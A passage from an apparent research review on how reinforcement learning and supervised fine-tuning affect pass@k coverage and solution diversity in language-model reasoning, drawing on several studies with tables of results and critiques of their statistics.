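After training, a model can fail many problems it used to solve and solve as many new ones, leaving its pass@k score unchanged. Wu and colleagues therefore counted gains and losses separately. They call a correct answer reachable if its probability exceeds a small threshold ε, meant to be the lowest probability at which the answer would realistically appear in a finite sample. An answer needs a probability of about 3/k to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in k samples, which is about 0.15 per cent for 2,048 samples and 0.04 per cent for 8,192.

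The researchers recorded whether each model produced the correct answer within the sampling budget. For the smaller models, they drew up to 8,192 answers per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other fields. They drew half as many for the 14-billion-parameter models and 256 for OLMo. All texts that reach the same verified result count as one answer, so the figures are in effect counts of problems.

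| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every trained model lost more problems than it gained, but kept at least 88 per cent of those its starting model had solved. Some changes would occur even if training did nothing, because a model may solve a problem near the threshold in one set of samples and miss it in the next. Chance should produce about as many losses as gains. ProRL's 163 losses and 36 gains are far too uneven to be explained by chance alone. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 23 losses and 16 gains, and chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about a third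 of the time.

Wu and colleagues also followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, counting the problems it solved within 256 attempts. Here too, the loss grew as training continued. After 30 steps, the model solved 13 of 675 olympiad problems that it hadn't solved before training, but no longer solved 22 that it had. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

### Learning from written solutions

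Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger model, had the opposite effect on pass@k in both studies. Yue and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's as k grew. They infer that a teacher can add reasoning patterns that reinforcement learning does not.

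Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem collection with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method. With 256 attempts per problem on six mathematics benchmarks, the fine-tuned model solved 101 problems that the original model didn't, but failed on 50 that the original solved. The DAPO model gained 48 and lost 112. They attribute DAPO's losses to the reinforcement-learning objective. However, supervised fine-tuning uses example solutions, which contain information that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't supply, so the results may differ partly because of what the model was shown.

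### Coverage can also rise

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training increased the number of problems solved in some cases and reduced it in others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, and trained a second copy of Qwen on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. The table gives the number of problems each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. CodeContests consists of programming problems, and BoxNet requires a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets.

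| Benchmark (problems) | Qwen, before | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma, before | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 27 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 23 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 23 | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| MATH500 (500) | 489 | 483 | 479 | 474 | 472 |
| CodeContests (377) | 238 | 240 | 228 | 210 | 207 |
| BoxNet (100) | 34 | 51 | 67 | 16 | 30 |

The base model overtook the mathematics-trained Qwen in pass@k between 64 and 256 attempts on MATH500 and between 256 and 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, CodeContests and BoxNet, the trained model was ahead at all six reported budgets, from 1 to 1,024 attempts.

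Changes in single-attempt accuracy do not predict whether a model will solve more or fewer problems when given many attempts, either. After training, Gemma's accuracy on BoxNet fell from 9.1 to 7.3 per cent, while the number of problems it solved rose from 16 to 30. It gave 2,819 fewer correct answers to the 16 problems it could already solve, and 1,011 correct answers to 14 new ones. Training had spread its correct answers over more problems, the reverse of the usual pattern. Cheng and colleagues attribute both rises and falls in the number of problems solved to changes in how often a model uses strategies it already has.

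### How few problems decide the result

Only four questions account for the changes in the AIME results. On AIME 2024, Qwen no longer solved two questions after training. Before training, it had answered one correctly 3 times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, it solved two questions that it had not solved before training, one with 24 correct answers and the other with one. Cheng and colleagues report a p-value of 0.5 for each year, so neither change is distinguishable from chance.

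Drawing a new set of samples from the same model could change these totals. If a model's true success rate on a question is 1 in 1,024, it will fail all 1,024 attempts about 37 per cent of the time. Of the four questions, only the one that went from 0 to 24 correct answers provides strong evidence of a real change.

CodeContests has more problems, but the net changes there are small as well. After training on mathematics and code, Qwen stopped solving 22 problems and started solving 12 others. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 12 per cent of the time, so the overall direction is uncertain. Training clearly changed what the model can do on particular problems, though, because some of the individual changes are much too large to be accidents. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved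 it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs saved time by sorting the list first. After training, all 1,024 attempts failed, and every program the model wrote was too slow. On another problem, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 74.

### Lucky guesses

A checker that looks only at the final answer will accept a correct number reached by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers are more varied is more likely to land on the right one by chance. This favours base models, whose final answers are usually more varied.

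Guessing is especially effective on multiple-choice questions when a model gets many attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, random guessing would get 99 per cent of the questions right at least once in 16 attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the Qwen base model got every question right at least once in 1,024 attempts, while the mathematics-trained model missed 2.5 per cent. This difference is therefore hardly evidence that the base model knows more science. Guessing may also affect results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that accounts for 26 of the 163 problems ProRL lost in the counts by Wu and colleagues.

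To check whether the models had guessed their correct answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind those answers on the hardest problems, which the models solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model gave at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after the researchers removed questions that seemed easy to guess, the base model did so for 5 of 6 problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Lucky guesses therefore do not account for most of the base model's rare successes, although these samples are small.

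Judging the reasoning is also hard. In one AIME solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 to get 805 instead of 905. It subtracts one total from the other, so the two errors cancel and the result is right. The method is sound, but a strict grader might reject the solution.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. According to Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning looks better by this measure because it encourages correct reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also accept that the measure can change which model has wider coverage. But the scores depend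 on who grades the reasoning, and graders could disagree about cases like the cancelling errors above.

The objection is weaker for programming problems, because a program must pass a whole set of tests and a guess almost never will. Yue and colleagues saw the base models catch up on these problems too. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the 22 problems that Qwen lost on CodeContests.

### Longer training and unfamiliar tasks

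Coverage fell as training continued in the runs by Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues, but Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that a longer and differently designed run might do better. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time, with a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced. They reported that coverage expanded, especially on tasks the starting model did badly on. In their view, the losses reported elsewhere are typical of fields such as mathematics, which the starting models had already learned well.

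The count of 36 gains and 163 losses comes from this ProRL model and seems to contradict the claim, but it excludes Reasoning Gym. This collection of generated puzzles was part of ProRL's training data and includes the tasks on which the claim mainly rests. Within Reasoning Gym, Wu and colleagues found gains on BoxNet, dice problems and a pattern-completion task, and losses on puzzles about counting legs, family relationships and power functions. They do not give a combined count, so we cannot tell whether gains or losses were more common.

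Part of the reported expansion may be due to answer format. The starting model often wrote a right answer in a form the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. Wu and colleagues made the checker more tolerant and got different results from those in the ProRL paper. They suggest that training expands coverage by teaching the required format or by combining skills the model already has.

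Format cannot explain every gain on BoxNet. On one puzzle, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemma produced no correct plans in 1,024 attempts before training and 749 after. They compared one plan from before training with one from after. Both were in a valid format, but the earlier plan delivered only one of the three boxes, while the later one delivered all three.

Even a change from 0 to 749 correct answers does not prove that training created a solution. A model with no successes in 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 0.29 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Training may have made a rare plan at least 250 times as likely, or it may have produced one that the model would otherwise never have written in any realistic number of attempts. Likewise, a model that gives no correct answers to a problem after training may still have a success rate of 1 in 10,000 on it.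 Pass@k can show that a solution became easier or harder to find within a given number of attempts, but not that it is new or gone.

### Different approaches to the same problem

The results so far do not show how many ways a model can solve a single problem. Cheng and colleagues studied this with 240 mathematics, science and programming questions, using 16 answers per question from Qwen before and after mathematics training. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the method in each answer, then grouped the descriptions with no information about which model wrote each answer or whether it was correct. Two answers counted as the same approach if they differed only in notation, wording, calculation errors or whether the calculations were written out or done in code.

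The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the decrease. It fell on all six benchmarks, with the largest decreases on the programming ones. On one programming question, 8 of the base model's 16 answers searched a sorted list, 6 compared every pair of numbers and 2 used a third method. After training, all 16 answers searched a sorted list.

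The same model solved 240 CodeContests problems, up from 238, so it used fewer approaches without solving fewer problems overall. However, the count of approaches includes those in wrong answers, so some of the decrease may come from dropping methods that never worked.

Of the trained model's 3,840 answers, 12.7 per cent used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These approaches may not be new to the base model, because 16 answers often miss an approach that it uses only occasionally. A second sample from the base model would also contain some approaches missing from the first. Without comparing two such samples, we can't tell how much of the 12.7 per cent comes from training.

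### Counting correct solutions with a program

D'Aliberti and colleagues avoid relying on a language model's judgement by using ModeBench, where the program that checks an answer also identifies its solution. Besides the graph-colouring and Countdown puzzles described earlier, the benchmark has three kinds of task:

- In Pantry, a planning task, two solutions are different if the final answers are different.
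- In MathIR, an algebra task, they are different if the sequence of steps is different.
- In the Python task, they are different if the programs return different sets of values.

Because the program recognises solutions only by these rules, the counts are reproducible, but they do not cover open-ended reasoning.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and two related methods: Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which combines objectives for different numbers of attempts. They measured the chance that two correct answers use different solutions, with five training runs per setting. This chance fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and task. On the Python task, the number of held-out problems for which the model found more than one solution fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO. The chance is calculated only from correct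 answers, so losing methods that never worked cannot explain the decrease.

Sampling more answers restored little variety. With 32 answers per problem, the measured chance that two correct answers differ changed by at most 0.01. When d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol, they found between one and four solutions to Python problems that have several hundred on average. Across seven commercial and open models of this class, 99.1 per cent of answers on the first three difficulty levels were correct, but the chance that two correct answers differed was only 0.23. This chance was 0.57 for the most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters, although that model answered only 27 per cent of its problems correctly.

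### Storing solutions that training might lose

To counter the loss, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution the first time the model finds it during training. Later updates add maximum-likelihood training on the stored examples for that problem, weighting each solution equally no matter how often the model found it or whether it samples it again. Re:Max adds this replay to MaxRL, and Re:Dr adds it to Dr. GRPO.

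On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max raised average pass@8 across the five tasks by 0.36, or 90 per cent, compared with Dr. GRPO. The effective number of solutions was 1.9 times as high. Re:Dr raised pass@8 by 0.34, so most of the improvement does not depend on the switch to MaxRL. Replay also improved accuracy and diversity on average for the other two models tested, which have one and three billion parameters.

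Accuracy may have improved because a weak model rarely succeeds, and replay gives it repeated practice on each success. Replay requires no extra rollouts, but it adds a training update on up to 16 stored answers for each prompt. Replaying solutions with equal weight, rather than in proportion to how often the model found them, preserved about 0.6 more solutions per graph-colouring problem but made no overall difference to accuracy.

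The extra solutions were useful when the task changed. After a model gave eight answers to a problem, an option such as a colour or an ingredient was removed. In all five tasks, the eight answers were more likely to include one that still worked if the model had trained with replay.

However, much of the concentration remained even with replay. On harder graph-colouring problems, replay raised the effective number of solutions from 1.04 to 1.55 under Dr. GRPO and from 1.13 to 1.48 under MaxRL. Replay stores only solutions the model has already found, so it cannot help with those that never appear in a rollout. On the Python and Pantry tasks, where the starting model produced varied solutions, a KL penalty did better than replay. But on average across the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the starting model's diversity, a KL penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity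 led to lower accuracy.

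## At which point in a response, and in which training stage, is diversity lost?

A model can stop producing a correct solution because it no longer starts writing that solution, or because it starts and then makes a mistake. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated these two failures using Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The puzzles are small enough for a program to list every valid solution, including those the model never writes.

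Zhou and Li group a puzzle's solutions by their first number and first operation, and call each group an entrance family. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, one family begins with "4 ×" and another with "5 −". The probability of solving a puzzle through family b is then a product:

P(solve through b) = P(begin with b) × P(finish correctly, having begun with b)

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to compute its baseline. They also tested public checkpoints from someone else's GRPO run on the instruction-tuned version of the model. In the table, coverage is the average share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear in 320 samples, and all figures are percentages.

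| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Coverage fell by 67 per cent under PPO and by 43 per cent under GRPO. The PPO figure is measured from step 50, because fewer than 3 per cent of the untrained model's outputs had a valid format. Training first widened the range of solutions by teaching the format, then narrowed it to about its original size.

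Some of the later fall came from 33 puzzles that the PPO model stopped solving altogether. None of the final model's outputs on these puzzles contained a readable answer, so the format may have broken down. But coverage also fell from 56.4 to 28.6 per cent on the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both steps.

### The opening of a solution

Zhou and Li compared the log-probability of each token in solutions written by the program under an early and a late checkpoint. With PPO, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first arithmetic operator and by 0.28 afterwards, a ratio of 16. With GRPO, it fell by 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11.

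These ratios overstate the opening's share of the loss, because the opening contains far fewer tokens than the rest of the solution. Under PPO, the total fall was 8.5 nats before the operator and 3.1 after it, so the opening accounts for about three quarters of the loss. On a typical solution, the probability of the opening fell by a factor of about 4,900, and that of the remainder by a factor of about 21.

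It is also unclear how much of the early fall concerns the choice of number. Zhou and Li attribute the largest change to the number that selects the family, immediately before the operator, but their breakdown by position shows a change of only 0.9 nats there. The largest change, 7.5 nats, is three tokens before the operator. Some of the shift may come from the text that introduces a calculation in the program, which the trained model had learned to write differently.

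A more direct test is to supply the opening of a solution and let the model continue. When the prompt contained no opening, the final PPO model solved puzzles through a chosen family in 1.8 per cent of attempts. When the prompt ended with the family's first number and operator, it did so in 21.2 per cent. Random arithmetic from there would reach the target about 7 per cent of the time. The model's success rate from the same supplied openings had also risen by 10.7 percentage points since step 50, so it got better at finishing solutions while becoming less likely to start some of them.

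The final GRPO model gained less, from 10.4 to 18.8 per cent. Its chance of reaching any correct solution fell from 43.4 to 35.4 per cent when the prompt supplied the opening, so the openings it generated were better on average than the ones it was given.

When given the opening, the model could still complete many of the routes it had recently abandoned, but few of those it had rarely or never taken. For 28 families that appeared in at least 5 per cent of samples at step 50 and in none of 320 at step 275, supplying the opening led to a correct solution in 52.9 per cent of attempts. For a wider set of 276 unused families, the rate was 8.7 per cent.

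### Mixing in an earlier checkpoint

If a model late in training can still complete a solution but rarely starts it, weights from an earlier checkpoint might make it start that solution more often. Zhou and Li replaced the weights in blocks 20 to 28 of the PPO model with the average of their values at steps 50 and 275. They compared this with other methods on 100 puzzles, with 64 samples per puzzle. The figures are percentages.

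| Change to the step-275 model | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 28.2 | 12.5 |
| Sampling temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Layers mixed with step 50 | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Half the samples drawn from step 50 | 16.1 | 21.1 |

Mixing layers raised coverage by four percentage points, a relative increase of 37 per cent, with no sign of lower accuracy. Four points is small compared with the 33.7 per cent that the step-50 model reached with more samples. Drawing half the samples from the earlier model recovered much more coverage, but those samples had that model's poor accuracy.

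Changing the sampling achieved nearly as much as mixing the layers. The evaluation had sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability. In a separate sweep with 320 samples per puzzle, removing this limit raised coverage from 10.8 to 13.8 per cent, while pass@1 went from 28.4 to 27.7. Some of the missing solutions were therefore just below the sampling cut-off. The success of layer mixing doesn't confirm that the opening of the response is the critical point, because the mixed weights affect every token.

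### Branching points in longer responses

Only six to ten tokens follow the opening in a Countdown solution, so the first choice is bound to matter a great deal, but in a long mathematical argument a model can change direction many times. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after RLVR, position by position, on the trained model's responses to AIME 2024 problems. One version was trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe.

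The trained and untrained models' token distributions were nearly identical at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. The average difference was largest near the start of a response, declined through the middle and rose slightly at the end, but large differences occurred throughout. Training mostly reordered tokens that were already likely. Where the distributions differed clearly, the trained model's top token was among the untrained model's top three in over 90 per cent of cases for SimpleRL and over 80 per cent for DAPO. Under DAPO, only about 5 per cent of these top tokens had a probability below 0.01 in the untrained model.

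Meng and colleagues then generated responses with the untrained model, but used the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a threshold. With SimpleRL as the trained model, substituting about 38 tokens per response, or 4 per cent of the text, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 to over 25 per cent, the trained model's level. Matching DAPO's 44 per cent took about 280 tokens. When they instead substituted the untrained model's tokens into the trained models' responses, about 29 were enough to erase SimpleRL's gain and about 173 to erase DAPO's.

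Both studies support the view that reinforcement learning acts mainly on a small share of the choices in a response. The longer responses still needed dozens or hundreds of substitutions, so the studies don't support the stronger idea that one or two branching points decide everything. The substitutions changed accuracy, but Meng and colleagues did not test whether they also restored or removed alternative solutions. They measured differences along the trained model's own responses, so their comparison could not include routes that the model had abandoned. Zhou and Li's program-written solutions do include such routes.

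Zhou and Li's own tests on mathematics fall between the two. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after SimpleRL training on six benchmarks and recorded the first complete calculation in each response. The entropy of these first calculations fell by 30 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 41 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter model, while pass@64 barely changed. The shift in probability was spread over a broad early part of the response, with no jump at a single token.

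When given a first calculation that only the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had used, the trained model reached a correct answer in 85 per cent of attempts on GSM8K and 71 per cent on MATH500. It still had hundreds of tokens to write after that calculation, so it may sometimes have returned to its usual method.

### Diversity loss before reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, which many models go through before reinforcement learning, can also reduce diversity. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded mathematics questions with solutions. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. As training went on, Gemma's 100 responses to each GSM8K test question contained fewer distinct answers and sequences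 of calculations.

The proposed explanation for the drop in pass@k is overconfidence. A model that already fits its training examples can keep lowering its loss by moving their probabilities closer to 1. On a new question it then tends to commit to one answer, and if that answer is wrong, further attempts rarely help. Success rates on individual questions therefore moved towards 0 or 1, which lowers pass@k even as average accuracy improves.

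Later reinforcement learning did not reliably restore the lost diversity. When Dang and colleagues applied PPO to several fine-tuned Qwen checkpoints, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k could fall further. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper by four of the same researchers, makes the stronger claim that pass@k does not recover with reinforcement learning or self-improvement. The one-logit model would predict this lack of recovery.

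Averaging the weights of the final fine-tuned model with those from the end of the first pass almost completely restored pass@k and improved pass@1. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data. Averaging worked much better in Dang and colleagues' experiment than in the Countdown experiment, perhaps because it was partly undoing overfitting.

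Training does not always reduce pass@k. Fine-tuning the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 varied problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 did not lower pass@k on AIME 2024, although its growth slowed before that of pass@1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) also finds no consistent loss from reinforcement learning when comparing several trained models with their starting models at one, five and ten attempts. However, ten attempts is a weak test, because the reversals that Yue and colleagues reported typically appeared after tens or hundreds.

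### One model family, stage by stage

Attributing the loss to a stage requires checkpoints from the whole sequence. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Three lines of training start from the same base model:

- Think learns from 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, then goes through preference training and RLVR.
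- Instruct continues from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint with 2.2 million examples from a broader set of sources and no reasoning traces, then goes through the same later stages.
- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt across 15 tasks, removed the reasoning, and measured the average distance between embeddings of the final answers. The table gives the result as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

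| Line | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | (no such stage) | (no such stage) | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning. Instruct lost much more than Think in DPO, partly because it had more left, but it also lost a larger share of what remained (37 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for Think). The same method can therefore have very different effects depending on the training that came before it, so no single stage is responsible in general. On GSM8K, Instruct lost diversity equal to 37 per cent of the base model's in the reinforcement-learning stage alone.

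Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in fine-tuning to the data, since text from two teachers is more alike than text from many sources. The comparison suggests this but does not isolate the effect of the data, because the two lines also learn different kinds of task and Instruct began its fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think checkpoint. Its 62 per cent therefore reflects a partial recovery after a second round of training.

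In a separate test of the output format, the Think models answered without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell on all six tasks with checkable answers, but diversity did not recover, so the narrowing was already in the weights.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 57 to 64 per cent of the decline in diversity remained in mathematics, 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

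RL-Zero's 93 per cent is weak evidence that rewards don't reduce diversity, because reinforcement learning hardly changed the model's accuracy on GSM8K. The RL-Zero versions answered 50 to 61 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

Zhou and Li reach a more favourable view of Olmo 3, because the entropy of its first calculation stayed between 1.14 and 1.27 nats from fine-tuning through DPO and RLVR. But their comparison begins after fine-tuning, the stage in which Karouzos and colleagues found the largest loss of diversity in the Think line. The two groups also measure different things, and a model can vary the calculations in its reasoning and still present its conclusions in much the same way.

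### Open-ended writing

Concern about lost diversity in open-ended text began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the answers. According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF made a model's responses more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts.

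Their own measurements of Olmo 3, a recent model, show a similar effect. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas, the average distance between 16 stories fell from 0.54 in the base model to about 0.20 in the finished Think and Instruct models, and the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. But a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think, so a test based on vocabulary would have shown diversity increasing.

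A language-model judge preferred the narrower models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, so some of the base model's variety may have come from weak or incoherent writing. RL-Zero kept almost all of the variety but won only about half its comparisons, as expected, because its training did not reward stories.

On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity. Its answers still often contradicted one another, but the researchers could not tell whether this reflected a range of views or inconsistency. Instruct's answers became more uniform in phrasing and position.

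Some of these losses occur before preference training. Think's diversity fell on all 15 tasks during supervised fine-tuning. For models that go through both stages, comparing only the base model with the finished one would wrongly attribute that earlier loss to preference training.

### Narrow data or the reward?

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both leave one dominant solution, but for different reasons. Maximum-likelihood fine-tuning fits the model to the distribution of its examples. A perfect fit gives a solution all the probability if it is the only one shown for a question, or a quarter if it is one of four equally common ones. In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the expected reward doesn't depend on how the model divides probability among correct solutions, so the narrowing comes from the way training proceeds.

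Zhou and Li varied the data directly. They fine-tuned the GRPO run's starting model on Countdown puzzles with one, two, four or eight program-written solutions each. They then tested it on the same held-out puzzles. The figures are percentages.

| Training | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one solution per puzzle | 12.0 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuning, two solutions | 22.1 | 55.1 |
| Fine-tuning, four solutions | 33.3 | 70.9 |
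| Fine-tuning, eight solutions | 29.3 | 76.6 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning on more solutions per puzzle broadened coverage without necessarily reducing accuracy. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) similarly reports that fine-tuning on a careful mixture of sources covers more of the rarely used methods and can generalise better than reinforcement learning. Even one solution per puzzle gave the Countdown model much wider coverage than GRPO did, though none of the fine-tuned models matched GRPO's accuracy. The program that wrote the fine-tuning examples also supplied solutions that a model trained with GRPO would have had to find on its own.

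Broad fine-tuning data did not protect the model's diversity during reinforcement learning. Zhou and Li continued training the four-solution model with GRPO for 500 steps, and the entropy of its responses fell to an average of 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates. Entropy only indirectly indicates how many solutions remained, but the fall cannot be due to a narrow set of examples. Broader fine-tuning data gives reinforcement learning more solutions to start from, but keeping them requires changing the reinforcement learning itself.

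## When does concentration help, and when does it damage the model?

Someone who takes a single answer from a model benefits whenever training moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, and loses nothing if the alternatives disappear. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts and training raises this to 90 per cent. To do as well with the original model, the user would need seven attempts at every such problem and a reliable way to pick out a correct answer, whereas the training is done only once.

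Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, to follow instructions, then trained it further with GRPO on scores from a reward model. Tomihari compared the model before and after GRPO by sampling N answers from each version and keeping the best. The gap between them narrowed as N grew, which would happen if GRPO had partly concentrated probability on good answers that the model could already write. For example, suppose scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before GRPO, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 afterwards. On average, the trained model leads by 1 with a single sample but only by about 0.1 with the best of 16. If every score had risen by 1 with no loss of spread, the lead would stay at 1. An upper limit on the reward would also narrow the gap, so concentration may not explain all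 of the narrowing.

### Training on problems the model already solves

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask when further concentration stops helping. They call an update overtraining if the problem it trains on can no longer improve the chosen measure. A small rise in a problem's success rate m raises its pass@k by about k(1 − m)^(k−1) times as much. At k = 256, this multiplier is 198 for m = 0.001 and practically zero for m = 1/8. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, so its estimated pass@256 is already within about 10^−15 of 1. Under pass@256, then, most updates in an ordinary run are overtraining.

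Yuan and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that any success rate high enough to produce a success in eight attempts also makes pass@256 almost 1. A problem with a success rate of m = 0.005 yields a success in about 4 per cent of groups of eight, but its pass@256 is only 0.72. In a training set full of such problems, a single success in a group would often be luck.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight rose from 16 to 64 per cent. After the fifth epoch, success on the training problems rose further, from 69 to 77 per cent, while accuracy on MATH500 stayed near 72 per cent. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, and pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

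To find out which updates caused the damage, the researchers trained versions only on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, and training on groups with more successes tended to lower it further. This fits the overtraining account, but the sign of the updates also changed with the number of successes. With rewards of 1 and −1, a group with no successes produces only penalties, and a group with eight produces only positive updates. Penalties alone had already preserved pass@256 in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, so this test cannot separate the effect of solved problems from the effect of positive rewards.

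Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much it could still add to pass@k, averaged over the success rates that might have produced the observed rollouts. With k set to 16, as in the main experiments, the weights are 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19 for problems with zero, one, two and three successes, and BBG skips all the others. Yuan and colleagues combined BBG with weighted REINFORCE, which reduces the weight of positive rewards. Each pair in the table is pass@1 and pass@256, in per cent.

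| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
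| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, BBG kept the base model's coverage but hardly extended it, and it lost one to two points of pass@1. Its ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. Simply stopping after five epochs recovered much of the lost coverage with a quarter of the training.

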